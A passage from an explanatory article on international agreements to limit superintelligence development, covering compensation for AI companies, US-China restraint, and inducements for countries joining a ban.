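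Compensation could be expensive. Scher compares the CFC market, worth about $10 billion around the time of the Montreal Protocol, with Nvidia's value of $4 trillion in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because one figure is a market's sales and the other is a company's total value, but AI companies would still have more to lose than CFC makers did.

The main reward for the United States and China is each other's restraint. Forethought worries that the compute and algorithms China would gain under Plan A would leave it much better placed to win a race if the deal collapsed. The United States could reduce that risk by offering access to finished AI systems instead of the means to build new ones, but China would find that offer less attractive.

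Inducements are probably the better tool for the many countries that have little prospect of building superintelligence, because a modest benefit can outweigh what they give up. Inducements are less reliable for a government that expects a decisive advantage from cheating. The parties to a permanent ban would also have less to offer than those under Plan A, who can promise a share of the wealth from increasingly capable AI. They could share only the models they already had and whatever narrow systems the rules still allowed them to build.
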